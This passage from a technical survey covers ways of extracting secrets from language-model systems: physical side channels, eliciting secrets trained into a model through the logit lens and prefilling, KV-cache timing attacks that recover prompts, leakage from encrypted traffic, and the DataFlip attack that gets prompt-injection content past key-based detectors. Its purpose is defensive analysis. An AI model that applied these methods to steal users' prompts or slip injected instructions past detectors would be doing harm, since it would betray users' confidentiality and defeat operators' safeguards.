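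An attacker may not need access to the software. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) placed an electromagnetic probe next to the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, while it ran a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters. They trained a neural network to estimate the final hidden state from the recordings. For 50 words recorded more than 2,000 times each, the estimate identified the word the model was about to write 94% of the time, out of 128,256 possible tokens. For new words, the right token was among the top 100 in 67% of cases. They also reconstructed the general meaning of prompts from the estimated states, using an inverter trained on 2.7 million examples.

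The test conditions made recovery easier, because the researchers fixed the processor's speed, used an electrical signal to find the right part of each recording, and had the model give two-word answers. Even so, the test shows that running a model at home does not necessarily hide its internal states from someone who can get close to the device.

### Secrets trained into the weights

A model can also hold a secret that never appears in its prompt. Injectivity does not help recover it, because the theorem covers only the input. But if the model uses the secret to write an answer, its hidden states may contain traces of it.

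*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a guessing game. The researchers trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, to give hints about a secret word without writing it. Each version had a different word. The word never appeared in the training conversations or the prompt, so the model had to infer it from the hints it learned to give.

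To find the word, they used a technique called the logit lens. It takes the hidden state $h^{(\ell)}$ from an intermediate layer $\ell$ and treats it as if it came from the last one:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\!\left(W \, \text{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\right)$$

Here "norm" is the rescaling the model normally applies before its final matrix. In a model whose secret was "smile", the word became highly probable around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it. The researchers averaged the probabilities at layer 32 over the whole answer, removed the words the model had written, and kept the most probable of the rest.

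They also tried a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state down into features that people can often interpret. The table shows, for each method, the percentage of models whose word it found at least once in ten attempts.

| Method | Uses hidden states | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | No | 0 |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | No | 17.5 |
| Prefilled answer, before any hints | No | 15 |
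| Prefilled answer, after three rounds of hints | No | 70 |
| Another model guessing from the hints | No | 95 |
| Logit lens, top word | Yes | 35 |
| Logit lens, top five words | Yes | 75 |
| Sparse autoencoder, top word | Yes | 35 |
| Sparse autoencoder, top five words | Yes | 55 |

Hidden states revealed far more than direct questions, but guessing from the hints worked best. The 75% figure also reflects lenient scoring, since ten attempts with five words each allow up to 50 guesses.

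Later evidence suggests that narrow training can make hidden states look more revealing than they normally would be. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark with three kinds of secret. Some models were trained to have a secret word, others were trained to know the user's gender, and a third kind followed a Base64-encoded instruction in the prompt. In a first draft, the training data for the first two kinds contained no unrelated conversations, which made methods that use hidden states unrealistically effective on the secret-word models. The researchers added ten times as much ordinary chat data to correct this. The description of the 20 earlier models mentions no such data, so their results may have the same bias.

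In the revised benchmark, a small language model tried to guess each secret using different methods. The most effective was prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening of the secret-keeping model's answer, as if it had already agreed to reveal the secret, and the model continues from there. A variant has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time for the user's gender and the encoded instruction. The result for the encoded instruction needs some caution, because Base64 is easy to decode and the researchers deliberately chose a guessing model that could not decode it.

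The paper's summary says prefilling worked best in all settings, but no method worked well on the secret-word models when the attacker asked for the word directly. Training had strongly suppressed the English word in these models, and a prefilled answer often ended in a wrong word. The success rate rose sharply when the researchers combined prefilling with a request for the word in another language.

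Methods that use hidden states also improved the guesses for the other two kinds of secret, but less than prefilling did. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, and its hidden states may then contain no trace of it. By contrast, a model processes a secret in its prompt whether or not the answer depends on it.

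## What do response times, shared caches and encrypted traffic reveal?

Ordinary users can't read a model's hidden states, but they can time a server's responses to check whether someone has recently sent a particular text. On test servers, researchers have used such checks to recover text word for word. Someone watching the network can also learn from an encrypted answer, because encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the packets that carry them.

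### Why a familiar beginning gets a faster answer

In each layer, a model computes two vectors for every input token, a key and a value. When it processes a later token, it uses the keys to calculate how much weight to give each earlier token, and the values to take information from them. The server keeps these vectors in the KV cache so that it doesn't recompute them for each new token of the answer.

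Many servers keep the cache after finishing an answer. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two requests that begin with the same tokens have the same keys and values up to the first difference. The server can load the stored vectors for the second request and process only the remaining tokens. A different token near the start prevents all reuse after it, even if the rest of the text is identical.

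Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimate how much time this saves. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations to process one token, and an A100 GPU can perform up to 312 trillion per second:

$$\frac{14 \times 10^9}{312 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.000045 \text{ seconds}$$

That is 0.045 milliseconds, compared with about 0.00035 milliseconds to load the stored vectors. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the saving is about 0.45 milliseconds per token.

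The time saved by caching is hard to detect for one token but easy to detect for a long text. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) sent a 7-billion-parameter model requests that began with the same 2,119 tokens. Caching cut the time to first token from 149.6 to 32.8 milliseconds. The effect isn't limited to one program, since on an Apple M4 processor running different software, a shared beginning of 781 tokens cut the time from 1,861 to 173 milliseconds.

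### Guessing a prompt one token at a time

An attacker who shares a cache with a victim can search it for the victim's prompt. The attacker guesses how the prompt begins, sends that text and measures the time to first token. A fast response suggests that the text is in the cache. The attacker then tests candidates for the next token and keeps the one that gets the fastest response.

Suppose a prompt contains a secret of five random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, and the attacker knows the text around it. Guessing the whole secret at once could take

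$$100{,}000^5 = 10^{25}$$

attempts. If the attacker can confirm each token separately, the search takes at most

$$5 \times 100{,}000 = 500{,}000$$

attempts. This assumes that the server reuses single tokens, that every measurement is right and that the secret stays in the cache throughout.

Many servers reuse the cache only in whole blocks. Addagada found that recent versions of the serving program vLLM use blocks of 16 tokens by default. If all five tokens of the secret fall inside one block, the attacker sees no difference until every token is right. A block boundary within the secret lets the attacker search each part separately.

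| How the cache divides the secret | Most guesses needed |
|---|---|
| Single tokens | 500,000 |
| Blocks of two tokens | About 20 billion |
| Two tokens in one block, three in the next | About $10^{15}$ |
| All five tokens in one block | $10^{25}$ |

Noise also makes the search slower. If response times have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ measurements has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With $\sigma = 20$ milliseconds, an attacker looking for a saving of 0.45 milliseconds would need about 2,000 measurements just to make the error as small as the saving. A 16-token block saves 7.2 milliseconds, so eight measurements would be enough to do this. A correct guess is therefore easier to recognise when blocks are large, although the right text is much harder to guess.

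On a quiet local server, Song and colleagues could detect a single cached token. With one measurement, they identified 88% of cached tokens but wrongly flagged 10% of the others. Ten measurements raised the detection rate to 99% and lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.3%. An attacker testing 100,000 candidates would still get about 300 false alarms at each position, but could remove nearly all of them by testing again.

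But testing a guess also puts it in the cache, so the response to a repeated test will be fast even if the guess was wrong. Song and colleagues solved this by sending 15 unrelated requests, which pushed everything else out of the cache in about five seconds. With ten measurements per guess, finding the five-token secret would take up to 5 million measurements, and clearing the cache before each one would take about 290 days. An attacker could save time by testing many different guesses between clearings.

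Clearing the cache also removes the victim's text. An attacker can get a system prompt cached again by sending the application an ordinary message, but has to wait for other users to resend their private messages.

Cached text also expires after about five minutes without use at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the documentation that Song and colleagues cite. Even at 100 requests per second, an attacker could send only 30,000 requests in that time, less than a third of the candidates for one token. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek keeps its cache for hours to days. If the operator picks a new secret for each request, the attacker can't build on earlier guesses.

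None of these obstacles protects a secret with few possible values. Addagada points out that many business prompts follow a template, such as a request to show the transactions for a certain account. An attacker who knows the template has to guess only the account number, which has at most $10^8$ values if it has eight digits, compared with about $10^{83}$ for an arbitrary 16-token block from a vocabulary of 152,000. The attacker needs only one guess to check whether someone has just asked about a particular account, whatever the block size. According to Addagada, an attack called InputSnatch used templates to recover 62% of diseases but only 13.5% of symptom descriptions, which are longer and more varied.

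### Recovering prompts on test servers

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* was one of the first papers to carry out the whole search. Song and colleagues built a chatbot with a secret system prompt on SGLang, another serving program, and attacked it over a local network. The attacker could talk to the chatbot and also send raw text to the same server. A chat message put the system prompt into the cache, and the attacker then used raw requests to test guesses about the prompt.

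To choose good guesses, they trained a language model on a collection of more than 350,000 synthetic system prompts, after setting aside 200 as targets. They report a success rate of 89% and an average of 5.6 guesses and 111 requests per recovered token. That is about 20 requests per guess, which matches ten measurements of the guess and ten of a comparison text known not to be in the cache, so the total seems to leave out the requests that cleared the cache.

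Among the 100 targets with the best results, the attack recovered an average of 11.6 tokens, or roughly the first half-sentence, so the 89% is not the share of prompts recovered. The longest recovery was 81 tokens. Song and colleagues say the main limit was the predictor, not the timing. The program gave up on a position after 80 wrong guesses. If the hidden token were chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, 80 guesses would find it less than once in a thousand attempts.

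PromptPeek, an attack that Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *I Know What You Asked*, observes the order of the answers instead of measuring delays. When requests are waiting, SGLang first serves those that share the longest beginning with the cache. The attacker uses this rule to test a token in four steps:

1. The attacker sends a batch of identical dummy requests, each made of the text recovered so far and a very unlikely next token. The server processes the first few, which puts the dummy text in the cache.
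2. While other dummies are waiting, the attacker sends requests with real candidates for the next token, followed by more dummies.
3. The server sorts the queue. A wrong candidate matches one token fewer than the dummies do, so it drops behind them. The right candidate matches the victim's cached prompt to the same length as the dummies match their own text, so it keeps its place.
4. If an answer to a candidate arrives between the two groups of dummies, that candidate is right.

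Wu and colleagues report average success rates of 95% for attackers who know nothing about the prompt and 99% for those who know its template. These rates include prompts that the attack recovered only in part. The table gives the share recovered in full.

| Prompts | Complete, nothing known | Candidates per token | Complete, template known | Candidates per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-in templates | 31% | 212 | 94% | 132 |
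| Role descriptions | 78% | 126 | 99% | 68 |
| General instructions | 90% | 172 | 99.7% | 50 |

The attack sends more requests than the number of candidates, because it also sends dummies. The server could process up to 16 requests at once, and the attack needs more than 16 dummies on each side. In this test the attacker sent the candidates one at a time, so each one would have come with more than 32 dummies. A token that took 126 candidates would have required over 4,000 requests. Sending candidates in batches would reduce this considerably.

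More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten candidates to guess, but a few were very hard. In a question about the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 candidates without background knowledge but only 24 with it. In another prompt, the attack failed to find the first token of a Turkish sentence after 1,200 requests. Random keys would be among the hardest to recover, and Wu and colleagues suggest adding rare tokens to a prompt as a defence. Personal details in a known template were much easier, and recovering someone's sex, age, weight and height from a prompt asking for a diet plan took 60 requests.

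These experiments all ran on one GPU with simulated users. With more than 200 users, the attack recovered noticeably shorter prompts, because the users' requests filled the memory and pushed the target out of the cache. A public service also has many GPUs, and an attacker learns nothing unless their request reaches the one that holds the victim's text.

Song and colleagues also attacked a semantic cache, which stores finished answers and returns them for questions with a similar meaning. They tested whether someone had asked about a certain person with a certain illness. They detected 81% of such questions with one request and 95% with five. Questions about the same person with a different illness caused false alarms in 12% to 15% of cases. Because the attack doesn't require the victim's exact wording, it is suited to learning what private subjects someone asked about, but it is of little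 use for recovering a random string.

### Tests of commercial services

Live tests have shown that customers of some services shared a cache, but no one in these studies recovered an unknown prompt from a commercial service. The largest audit, *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025), tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 with prompts of 5,000 random letters. One account sent a prompt, and a second account sent one with the same first 95%. Random letters ruled out accidental matches, so a faster answer meant the server had reused the first account's text.

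They compared 250 such response times with 250 for completely new prompts, and counted caching as detected only if the difference would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests. They detected caching at eight providers. Unrelated customers shared a cache at seven of them, including OpenAI, where this happened in the service that turns text into vectors. For Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, only users in the same organisation shared a cache, as both companies' documentation stated.

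Gu and colleagues then tried to recover prompts token by token but failed, because they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token and their own guesses contaminated the cache. They considered the attack by Song and colleagues unlikely to threaten real services, since it ran without internet delays and relied on knowing what kind of prompts to expect. After Gu and colleagues reported their findings, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the service that had shared its cache.

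Checking for a long text that the attacker already has is much easier. Song and colleagues wrote an application that summarises documents with DeepSeek's public service. One user uploaded documents of about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens, and a second user tested which of 200 known documents the first had uploaded. The test was 89% accurate, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Learning that a law firm is studying a certain contract could be valuable even to someone who already has it. Gu and colleagues couldn't detect DeepSeek's cache from response times with 5,000-token prompts, perhaps because caching saves less time on shorter texts.

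In that application, both users' requests went through the developer's single DeepSeek account, so isolating accounts would not have separated the two users. Resellers such as OpenRouter can create the same problem on a larger scale, because they may send many customers' requests to a provider through one account. In *CacheProbe* (2026), Fahey tested this with about 9,000 requests to OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025.

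When Fahey's test accounts contacted the providers directly, none of the three shared a cache between them. When the same kind of request went through OpenRouter under its own credentials, it did find sharing:

| Provider | Evidence that OpenRouter customers shared a cache |
|---|---|
| Groq | The provider's own count of cached tokens showed reuse in 100% of tests |
| Fireworks | Average time to first token fell from 428 to 386 milliseconds |
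| OpenAI | The count of cached tokens showed reuse in 4.8% of tests |

The result for OpenAI is below the 50% threshold Fahey had set for this kind of evidence. Still, the prompts were random, so even a few matches mean the accounts were not completely separate. The sharing disappeared when each customer supplied their own key for the provider.

Groq's count of how much of a prompt came from the cache is useful to an attacker because it avoids the noise in response times, which alone did not show a significant difference for Groq. Fahey's audit of OpenRouter detected cache sharing but did not recover any prompts, and OpenRouter may have changed its system since. Fahey still concludes that OpenRouter's customers could potentially reconstruct each other's prompts. Gu and colleagues tried such reconstruction without success, although Fahey writes that they had demonstrated it at major providers.

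*KeyPooling* (2026) calls the loss of customers' separate identities "key pooling" and notes that it depends on the exact path a request takes, since requests for one model name may go through several accounts and servers. The paper also explains how an attacker might meet most caches' requirement for a long match before they reuse anything. Programming assistants and other agents often put public instructions and tool descriptions before the private request, so an attacker can copy thousands of the right tokens and guess only what follows.

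### Defences and their cost

The most direct defence is a separate cache for each user. The server can still reuse a user's own text, but another user's request never matches it. Chu and colleagues found that this increased the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% for a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% for a 70-billion-parameter one.

Isolating users' caches from one another reduces reuse more when a service's repetition comes from different users. In one collection of multi-turn conversations that Chu and colleagues examined, the cache reuse rate was 31% within a user's own requests and 9% between users, so a service with similar traffic would lose little reuse. In a collection of prompts for many different tasks, the rates were 0% and 63%, so a service with that traffic would lose most of it.

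The server can enforce isolation by adding a secret value, called a salt, to the calculation that looks up cached blocks. Addagada proposes computing a different salt $\sigma_p$ for each user $p$. The identifier of the first block is then

$$h_0 = H(\sigma_p \,\|\, \text{tokens in the first block})$$

where $H$ is a hash function, which turns any text into a short and practically unique number, and $\|$ joins two pieces of data. Each later identifier includes the one before it, so changing the first changes them all. Two users who send the same text get different identifiers and never share a block. The calculation takes about 1.3 millionths of a second, and vLLM already has a setting for such a salt. The real cost is the lost sharing.

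To avoid most of that loss, Addagada suggests adding the salt only where private text begins. With 2,000 tokens of common instructions and 119 private tokens, the server would keep an estimated 93% of the benefit of full sharing. With 1,500 common tokens, it would keep about 63%. Addagada extrapolated these figures from other measurements and did not test the design.

Selective sharing has the same aim but uses a detector to decide what is private. Chu and colleagues propose SafeKV, which treats every new block as private until a background check clears it for sharing. The check uses fixed patterns for things like telephone numbers, then a small language model, and a large one for doubtful cases. If a shared block later receives a suspicious burst of requests, SafeKV makes it private again. SafeKV removed up to 41% of the delay that full isolation added.

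*Mirage* (2026) points out that when a detector marks a common prompt beginning as sensitive, every user who sends it has to wait for the full computation. CachePrune reduces this delay by excluding individual tokens from sharing instead of whole blocks. In *CACHEPRUNE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that users' own text made up 8.8% of the prompts in one dataset, and a standard detector marked 2.3% of that text as sensitive. By sharing the rest, the system answered up to 4.5 times faster than one without sharing. An attacker who tried to guess the hidden tokens from the surrounding text recovered 2.2% of them exactly.

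| Defence | Effect on speed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each user | First token 2–39% later | Measured |
| Salt only before private text | Keeps up to 93% of the benefit of sharing | Estimated |
| SafeKV | Removes up to 41% of the delay from isolation | Measured |
| CachePrune | First token up to 4.5 times faster than without sharing | Measured |
| Sharing only runs of four or more tokens | Probably small | Not measured |
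| Delaying cached answers | Users lose the gain from caching | Not measured |

Song and colleagues suggest sharing only longer runs of tokens, which makes the attack harder but doesn't stop it. In their simulation, setting the minimum run to four tokens reduced the share of tokens that the attacker recovered from 92% to 49%, and raised the average number of requests per token from 215 to 471. The attacker was guessing ordinary English, which is predictable enough to guess four tokens at a time. For random tokens, the same change would require vastly more guesses.

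Delays would have to be large to hide the cache, since an attacker can average many measurements. Addagada simulated random delays and found that they reduced PromptPeek's success from 100% to less than 1%, but the simulation treats PromptPeek as a comparison of response times. The real attack uses the order in which answers arrive, so this result doesn't show that random delays would stop it.

Selective sharing poorly protects some of the hidden strings in system prompts. CachePrune treats system instructions as safe to share, but Song and colleagues set out to steal those instructions. Adding a salt only after the common instructions also leaves them exposed, although Addagada acknowledges that such instructions often contain confidential rules. A detector that looks for names and account numbers may also miss a random key. The operator would have to mark these strings as sensitive.

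Even a separate cache for each user might not protect a system prompt. In the attack on the chatbot, the attacker's own chat message put the prompt into the cache. If the server attributed that message and the attacker's raw requests to the same user, correct guesses would still match the cached prompt. The operator would need to separate the application's cache from raw requests or not accept raw requests.

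### What an eavesdropper can read from an encrypted answer

Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each piece as soon as the model produces it. An eavesdropper, such as someone who controls a Wi-Fi network, can record the size and arrival time of each encrypted packet, but doesn't send requests and can't see any text.

Encryption normally leaves the length of a message almost unchanged. If each packet contains one token and the same amount of other data, its size therefore reveals how many characters the token has. Suppose the other data takes up 100 bytes and the answer is "The patient has diabetes". With the space before each word counted as part of its token, the packets would be as follows:

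| Token | Characters | Packet size in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| The | 3 | 103 |
| patient | 8 | 108 |
| has | 4 | 104 |
| diabetes | 9 | 109 |

The eavesdropper subtracts 100 from each size and gets the lengths 3, 8, 4 and 9. "The student has homework" would produce the same lengths, so four tokens are not enough to identify the sentence. For a longer answer, a guess has to match many more lengths and still make sense, and the eavesdropper can use a language model to find likely texts. Weiss and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can work. Gu and colleagues report that the attack partly recovered the text of encrypted answers from token lengths.

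Some providers send several tokens in each packet, which hides the individual lengths. If the example arrived in two packets, the eavesdropper would learn only that the first pair of tokens has 11 characters and the second has 13, and many more sentences would fit those lengths. *NetEcho* (2025) describes how an attacker can estimate the number of tokens in each packet if packets arrive at steady intervals, but the attacker still learns only the combined length of those tokens. *NetEcho* aims to recover whole conversations. It compares six ways of observing the traffic across seven common kinds of deployment by measuring how much each one reveals about the topic of the conversation.

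Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) tries only to identify the topic of the user's prompt, not the words of the answer. It trains a classifier on the sequence of packet sizes and the time gaps between packets. Answers about the same subject may have a typical length and timing, which the classifier can learn without working out the length of any token. The attack therefore also works against providers that group tokens together.

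The gaps between packets can be especially revealing if the server uses speculative decoding, a method for producing text faster. A small model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one step. The main model keeps the proposals up to the first one it rejects, then adds a token of its own. If the small model proposes four tokens and each has a probability $a$ of passing once the earlier ones have passed, the average number of tokens per step is

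$$1 + a + a^2 + a^3 + a^4$$

The value of $a$ might be 0.9 for predictable text and 0.5 for surprising text, which gives 4.1 and 1.9 tokens per step respectively. Predictable passages therefore arrive in larger bursts, and an eavesdropper can see where they are. Gu and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, by Carlini and Nasr and by Wei and others, that used the delays between packets in this way to extract answers more successfully.

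Encrypted traffic reveals less about random strings than about ordinary language. If an answer contains a random key of seven capital letters, the tokenizer might split it into tokens of three, three and one letters. There are $2^6 = 64$ ways to divide seven letters, so the token lengths can reveal at most 6 of the key's 33 bits. With speculative decoding, the key would probably arrive one token at a time because the small model couldn't predict it, so an eavesdropper might be able to locate the key but not read it.

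A hidden system prompt is safer still from an eavesdropper, because it doesn't travel over the user's connection. The eavesdropper would have to reconstruct the model's answer from the traffic and then infer the prompt from that answer, with errors at both stages.

Providers can make packet sizes less informative by adding random or fixed amounts of padding. In the example, padding every packet to 120 bytes would increase the traffic by 13% and hide all four lengths. It would not hide the number of packets or the gaps between them, which *Whisper Leak* also uses. Sending the whole answer at once would remove the gaps, but users would wait several seconds for a long answer, and its total length would still be visible unless the provider padded that too.

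## Do defences that depend on a secret string keep that string secret?

Several defences against prompt injection put a secret string into the model's input to stop or detect instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page, email or other document. The string only has to be kept from the attacker, who often never sees the model's output, so keeping it secret is fairly easy. But the model has to read the string to use it, and the attacker can write instructions to the model. Researchers have defeated the best-known of these defences without learning its secret string.

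### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection checks a document, before the application uses it, by asking a separate detection model to repeat a random key while ignoring the document. A missing key suggests that the model has followed an injected instruction instead. With $g$ for the detection model, $s_k$ for the instruction containing key $k$, $x$ for the document and $\|$ for joining two texts, the rule is

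$$D(x) = \begin{cases} \text{contaminated} & \text{if } k \notin g(s_k \,\|\, x) \\ \text{clean} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The key has to be unpredictable. If it were always "OK", an attacker could pass the test by planting an instruction to answer "OK".

The test works only if injected instructions reliably distract the detection model. In *DataSentinel*'s experiments, known-answer detection with a standard model raised false alarms on up to 10% of clean documents and missed up to 21% of documents containing one kind of optimised attack. A model trained to resist injection did worse, missing 99% of documents in a test where the attacker had optimised the text to evade detection. Of the missed documents, 5% still made the same model carry out the attacker's task in the application.

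DataSentinel therefore trains the detection model to be more easily distracted. The training is a game between the detector and a simulated attacker:

$$\min_g \Big[ \max_{x_c} \big( -\ell(k,\, g(s_k \,\|\, x_c)) - \alpha\, \ell(y,\, f(s \,\|\, x_c)) \big) + \beta\, \ell(k,\, g(s_k \,\|\, x)) \Big]$$

Here $f$ is the application's main model, $s$ is the application's own instruction, $x_c$ is a contaminated document and $y$ is the output the attacker wants. The loss $\ell$ measures how far a model's output is from a target. The simulated attacker looks for a document that makes the detector return the key and the main model produce $y$. The defender then adjusts the detector $g$ so that it fails to return the key on such documents but still returns it on clean ones. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each goal. The full formula averages over many tasks.

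Training took three rounds on 500 summarisation tasks and about three hours on one GPU. Against nine existing attacks, the trained detector raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of contaminated documents. Each check took 1.6 seconds, while the main model took 15.3 seconds to process a task.

DataSentinel is much less useful against users who try to extract a system prompt. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) found that it flagged only 38.3% of such queries, because a request for hidden text often doesn't look like an attempt to take over the model's task.

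### Using a key without knowing it

*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called DataFlip that makes the detection model return the key. The model receives the key and the document in the same context, so an attacker who doesn't know the key can still refer to it in an instruction placed in the document.

DataFlip requires the attacker to know how the defender words the detection instruction, but not the key. The attacker plants a conditional instruction in the document. When the detection model reads it alongside the request to repeat a key, the model returns the key, so the document passes as clean. The main model receives no such request, so it carries out the attacker's task.

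The defender can't prevent this by removing the key from the context, because the detection model would then be unable to repeat it. Making the model more easily distracted doesn't help either. Suppose the detection model follows the defender's instruction with probability $\epsilon_1$ and the injected one with probability $\epsilon_2$. An ordinary injection escapes detection only in the first case, so the miss rate is $\epsilon_1$, and DataSentinel's training lowers it. With DataFlip, the model returns the key in both cases:

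$$P(\text{miss}) = \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$$

Training that reduces $\epsilon_1$ by increasing $\epsilon_2$ leaves this sum unchanged. If the model always follows one instruction or the other, the sum is 1 and the detector misses every attack. The detector can catch DataFlip only when the model does something else, such as taking the wrong branch of the condition.

Choudhary and colleagues tested the released DataSentinel detector on seven kinds of injected task, using 600 contaminated documents for each. They also gave the documents to four main models, two of which appear in the table. Attack success is the average quality of the model's answers to the injected task, counting flagged documents as zero.

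| Injected task | Documents flagged (%) | Success, GPT-4.1 (%) | Success, Claude 4 Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech detection | 1.3 | 45.0 | 64.5 |
| Grammar correction | 2.5 | 42.2 | 50.3 |
| Spam detection | 5.0 | 59.3 | 84.3 |
| Sentiment analysis | 6.3 | 59.8 | 88.8 |
| Duplicate sentence detection | 11.8 | 51.5 | 58.2 |
| Logical inference between sentences | 12.7 | 72.8 | 74.2 |
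| Summarisation | 53.5 | 11.5 | 14.4 |

The paper's summary gives the lowest detection rate as 1.5% and the highest attack success as about 88%. For sentiment analysis on Claude 4 Sonnet, the attack would have scored 93.8% without a detector, so the detector lowered its success by only five percentage points. The detector did best on summarisation, the task used in its training. The low attack success scores for summarisation also reflect strict scoring, since the two models scored only 40% to 43% when asked directly.

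In a separate experiment, Choudhary and colleagues checked whether the detection model was following the injected instruction. They asked it to return the key followed by a word that the defender's instruction did not mention. With 500 random keys, it returned both the key and the word 94.8% of the time.

This attack is called key extraction, but it defeats the defence without the attacker ever receiving the key. The key appears only in the detection model's output, which the defender's software reads, so generating a new key for every document would make no difference.

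### Why earlier tests missed the problem

*DataSentinel* had already tested two handwritten attacks that, much like DataFlip, used a condition to make the detection model complete the key test and the main model perform the attacker's task. With sentiment analysis as the injected task, the trained detector missed none of these attacks, but it missed 93.7% of DataFlip's documents.

The wording was different, and DataFlip's documents contained only the attack, while the earlier ones also included ordinary text. Neither paper tests which difference mattered, but a modest change in the attack evidently reduced detection from almost perfect to almost zero. This supports Choudhary and colleagues' argument that training on known attacks gives limited protection, because an attacker can express the same condition in many ways.

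An attacker can also automate the search for such text. *DataSentinel* tested a method that generates random stand-in keys and searches for a document that makes the detector return whichever key it is given. After 50 search steps, the detector missed at most 6% of these documents for six of the seven application tasks. It missed 87% when the application's task and the attacker's task were both sentiment analysis, because the attacker could then change the answer without planting an instruction.

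A search in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) was more successful. With access to the model's weights but not the key, the search found a 20-token addition that raised attack success against DataSentinel from 0% to 100% on a spam detection task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) calls defences like DataSentinel "secret-knowledge defenses" because they rely on information the attacker is assumed not to have.

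*PromptLocate* (2025) builds on DataSentinel, using its detector to find which part of a document contains the injected instruction. The paper assumes a strong attacker who knows the detection model, the detection instruction and the set of possible keys, but not the key itself. DataFlip needs even less knowledge, so the detector can be unsafe even if this assumption is correct.

DataSentinel's training turned an unusable detector into one that worked on ordinary attacks, although DataFlip could still get past it. Choudhary and colleagues claim that the training made the detector worse, but their comparison is misleading. The untrained model missed only 5% to 12% of DataFlip's documents, while the trained one missed 47% to 99%, but the untrained model also flagged 79% to 100% of clean documents. Averaged over the seven tasks, it flagged 88% of clean documents and 92% of DataFlip's, so it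 could hardly tell them apart.

They consider several repairs and expect none to solve the problem. Keeping the wording of the detection instruction secret would make the attack harder, but an attacker could still write text that makes the model treat a request with a fixed answer differently from a real task. Checking every part of a document separately would soon take too much computation as documents got longer. They suggest examining which parts of the input the detection model used to produce its answer, instead of checking only whether the answer contains the key.

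### Fixed and fresh separators

A separator, unlike a detection key, protects the boundary of untrusted text, and an attacker has to predict the closing separator to break out of that text. Polymorphic prompt assembling picks a separator pair at random from a pool of 84 for each request.

A fixed pool is weak because the application reuses its pairs. If it chooses uniformly among the 84 pairs, an attacker who learns one would need 84 attempts on average to encounter it again. An attacker with the whole public list doesn't need a leak and could put many closing separators in a single message.

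*Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* replaces the pool with a new pair for every request. Each marker contains the word BEGIN or END and 24 hexadecimal digits, which amount to 96 bits. For the closing marker, the digits come from

$$H(\text{"END:"} \,\|\, t \,\|\, s \,\|\, n)$$

where $H$ is the hash function SHA-256, $t$ is the time in nanoseconds, $s$ identifies the session and $n$ is a nonce, a random value of 16 bytes generated for this one request. The opening marker uses a different label, so its digits are different too.

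The paper compares fixed and fresh separators on 16 attack texts. The table shows some of the results, all for Llama-3.3-70B except the second row, which repeats the first attack on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Attack | Attempts with each type | Success, fixed pool | Success, fresh pair | Separator leaked, fixed pool | Separator leaked, fresh pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised spelling and urgency | 100 | 88% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
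| The same, on DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 45% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Manipulation of the context | 100 | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Instruction split into pieces | 30 | 87% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Invented boundary markers | 30 | 0% | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Request to repeat the boundary | 30 | 7% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The fall from 88% to 38% is too large to be chance, but greater secrecy probably doesn't explain it. The attack text was written in advance and neither type of separator leaked, so the attack couldn't have reused one. The fresh separators also had a different format from those in the pool, with long strings of digits that may have made the boundary easier for the model to recognise. Repeating the experiment with a single unchanging pair of separators in the new format would show how much of the improvement comes from the format alone.

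The difference on DeepSeek-V4-Flash is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence intervals are 36% to 55% for the fixed pool and 29% to 48% for fresh pairs. Some of the smaller tests are also less precise than the paper reports. With 30 attempts and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points, not 9. The large improvement for the split instruction is still convincing.

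Fresh separators do not stop the model from revealing the boundary. In the last row, the attack text included a request to repeat the boundary, and the model did so every time, as with direct extraction of a system prompt.

Using a fresh pair of separators for each request limits the harm of a leak. The attacker has to write the malicious text before the server generates the pair, and by the time a separator appears in an answer, the request it protected is over and the next request will use a different pair. This protection depends on the operator using each pair only once. If an agent kept the same pair while it read several web pages, a leak caused by the first page could help an attacker who controlled a later one.

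Even if a separator never leaks, it cannot force the model to ignore the text it encloses. The disguised attack still succeeded in 38% of attempts against new separator pairs that the attacker knew nothing about.

### What a keyed hash would add

SHA-256 is public, so anyone who knows the time, session identifier and nonce for a request can calculate its separators. The paper recommends replacing it with HMAC-SHA256, which also uses a secret key $K$ held on the server:

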